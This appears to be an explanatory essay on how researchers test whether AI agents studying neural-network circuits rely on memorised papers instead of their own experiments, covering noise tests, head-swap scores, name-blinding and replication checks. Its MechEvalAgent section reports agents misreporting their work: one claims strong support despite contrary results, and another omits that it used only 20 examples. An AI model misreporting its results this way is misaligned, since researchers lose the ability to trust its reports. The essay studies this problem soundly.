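In one published run, an agent studied head 9.9, which the original paper calls a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent noticed that the head attended to the person who was not giving anything. It then tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names and added a third person, and concluded that the head identifies human recipients. The agent's instructions had included the layer and head number, so it may have remembered the answer and then looked for evidence, although the record reads like an investigation from scratch.

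Agents can also guess the answer. Claude said it did not recognise the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, yet it described roughly the right procedure. The circuit for years was probably even easier to guess. It completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the published account sorts its 12 components into only two groups. The eight attention heads find the first year, and the other four components, called MLPs, favour later years. An agent that knew only whether each component was a head or an MLP could have grouped them all correctly.

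### The noise test

To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them. For each list of numbers that a tool produced, they shuffled a copy and gave the agent

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

With α = 0 the agent saw the true results, and with α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. The experiment used the indirect object task, with three runs at each of seven values of α. Accuracy hardly changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply. The paper concludes that memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance.

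If an agent's accuracy falls when its experimental results are very noisy, it isn't ignoring its experiments and reciting the paper. But it may still remember the paper and use the experiments to check it. Such an agent would keep its remembered answer when the results were true and abandon it when they were nonsense, so its accuracy would also fall at high noise.

The steady accuracy at lower noise also has two possible explanations. Haklay and colleagues say that it could reflect memory, or that the agent could still see the pattern. A rough calculation makes the second explanation plausible. In one prompt, head 9.9 gave 81% of its attention to the right name, Joseph. Suppose it spread the rest evenly over 14 other tokens. With α = 0.7, Joseph would still get about 25%. The shuffling would create a larger false peak elsewhere, but if the program shuffled each prompt separately, the position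 of that peak would vary. Averaged over many prompts, the right name would get 25% and each other token about 5%. With α = 0.9, the figures would be 9% and 6%, and the pattern would be hard to see.

A more direct test would be to mislabel the results. Researchers could tell the agent that it is studying head 9.9 but give it the results for head 5.5, which has a different role. If the agent still describes a name mover, it is relying on memory.

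### Grouping heads by swapping them

A published answer that an AI system has memorised can also be wrong. The original paper on the object-tracking circuit reports that 40 heads fetch the right object. When Haklay and colleagues checked them on 500 examples, one head attended most strongly to the right object 90% of the time and another only 2% of the time. The 42% figure for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, the supposed previous-token head, is also a real result of theirs, from 150 ordinary texts.

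They therefore proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. One set of weights in each head determines where it attends, and another determines what it copies from there. Haklay and colleagues swapped each set separately between every pair of heads in a circuit, measured how much the model's predictions changed on 40 prompts, and averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads. For each head, they then compared a, its average distance from the other heads in its group, with b, its average distance from the nearest other group:

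score = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is more like those in another group than those in its own. The table shows the average scores for the five circuits they tested this way.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
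| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups always scored higher than random ones, which suggests that the score measures something real. In four of the five circuits, the agent's higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published ones. There was no such relation in Pythia-160M.

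The score does not detect memorisation, because an agent that recited the published groups would get the published score. It also ignores the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly but be wrong about what they do. Heads in distant layers may fail the swap even if they do the same job, because each head's weights suit the activations it normally receives.

Haklay and colleagues, who call their method a proof of concept, suggest using the score to choose between runs. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published grouping, but it was the best of 15, so anyone who selects a grouping this way should score it again on new prompts.

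### Replacing names with codes

Another approach is to keep the model from recognising what it is studying. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) developed a way to do this while using Claude to choose targets for cancer drugs. The researcher replaces each gene's name with a code that stays the same across tables, shuffles the rows, and hides or blurs other details that could identify a gene. Claude then ranks the genes in two separate sessions, one with codes and one with names. The researcher translates the codes back and compares the two rankings.

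When Claude could see gene names, it ranked KRAS first in one type of bowel cancer and mentioned existing drugs against it, which were not in the data. When codes replaced the names, it ranked KRAS fifth. Across four cancers, Claude chose 20 genes from a list of 100, and on average 84% of its choices were the same with and without names. Both sets of choices included the same number of approved drug targets. In a similar test with about 500 large American companies, on average only 13 of the 20 investments it chose were the same.

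Cuccarese wants to measure how much of the answer comes from memory. He does not claim that the coded rankings are better, since knowing that drugs against KRAS exist is useful. But he ran each cancer only once with codes and once with names, and two sessions with identical prompts would probably also give somewhat different lists, so some of the 16% difference may be ordinary variation. The company test had five runs, but they also compared coded lists with named ones, not coded lists with each other.

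The codes may not have hidden KRAS either, in what looks like functional unblinding. Cuccarese notes that a mutation frequency of 42% in bowel cancer effectively identifies this gene, and Claude's explanation for the coded gene cites a frequency of 42.1%. Another explanation mentions the part of the protein where the mutations occur, which is not among the seven numbers he lists for each gene.

Hiding more can remove useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models predicted cuts in companies' credit ratings significantly worse from anonymised texts. They attribute this to lost information, not to the removal of knowledge about later events. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes the more drastic remedy of training a model from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events.

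### What a circuit study could hide

Attention head numbers are the easiest thing to hide from an AI analyst in a circuit study. Haklay and colleagues' agent already used a separate program to run its experiments, so the agent could refer to "head A" and the program could translate that into head 9.9.

Hiding the head number would achieve little if the agent still knew the layer. In the indirect object circuit, all the heads in each layer have the same role, except in layer 10, which has two heads with different roles. An agent that remembered the paper could get at least 16 of the 18 roles right from the layer alone. Blinding the agent would require hiding the layers too, although knowing which heads come first is useful because a head can only use information from earlier layers.

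Even without the model's name, an agent that learns that the model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each could narrow it down to a few candidates. The way the model splits words into tokens is another clue.

The task is the hardest part to disguise because the prompts are part of the evidence. An agent that has read about the indirect object circuit will probably recognise the sentence about Mary and John. It would then know the possible roles and would only have to work out which role each head has. The program could refer to words by number, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with their hidden texts, but then the agent could no longer write its own prompts to test its ideas.

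Hiding only the labels can still be informative. Researchers could run the agent several times with real labels and several times with codes in their place, then compare the difference between the two sets of runs with the variation within each set. This would show how much the labels helped, but not how much the agent gained from recognising the task.

### Circuits with no published analysis

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by testing agents on circuits that no one has written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* used 84 small networks with known algorithms and left out two based on the indirect object task, in case the agents remembered it. The agents had to propose and test an explanation of each component before they saw the list of five possible roles.

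The four models tested gave the correct role for 67% to 79% of the 163 components. Judging by the counts, two of the roles seem to belong only to attention heads and the other three only to MLPs. If so, an agent that always chose the most common role for each component type would be right 64% of the time. The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored 0.59 out of 1. Two people who didn't know which model had written each description checked some of the automated scores and mostly agreed with them.

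### Running the code instead of reading the report

An agent that remembers a result may also report it even when its own experiments contradict it. Bai and colleagues built a checking agent, MechEvalAgent, to catch such cases by running a study's code instead of only reading its report. They tested it on 30 studies. Agents had produced 20 of these, ten repeating known work and ten exploring open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

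MechEvalAgent answers a yes-or-no checklist about whether the conclusions match the results, the code runs, a replication gives the same numbers and the finding holds in other settings. The agent that repeats the study receives the plan and the code but not the report, so it cannot copy the reported numbers. This blinding is only partial because the plan states the hypothesis and the agent may remember the original paper. A separate agent compares the results and looks for signs that the replication used outside knowledge.

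In one study, an agent tried to find the indirect object circuit and reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But its circuit, run alone, kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent was repeating what it remembered from the literature. In another study, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full data gave 0.72.

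MechEvalAgent's answers agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, and reported 51 others. The experts took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for a study by an agent and about an hour for one by a human researcher. When Bai and colleagues let it read only the report, or read the code without running it, agreement fell to about 45%, whereas random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50%.

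The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each study was judged by only one of them. They also rated MechEvalAgent's verdicts above 4.7 out of 5, which is weak evidence because they had helped build it.

The 51 extra problems may include false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran each check three times and counted a failure if any run reported one. If a single run wrongly failed a sound study on a given item 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so about 14% of the time. Requiring two failures out of three raised agreement with the experts to 89.4%. None of the 30 studies was known in advance to be sound, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate.
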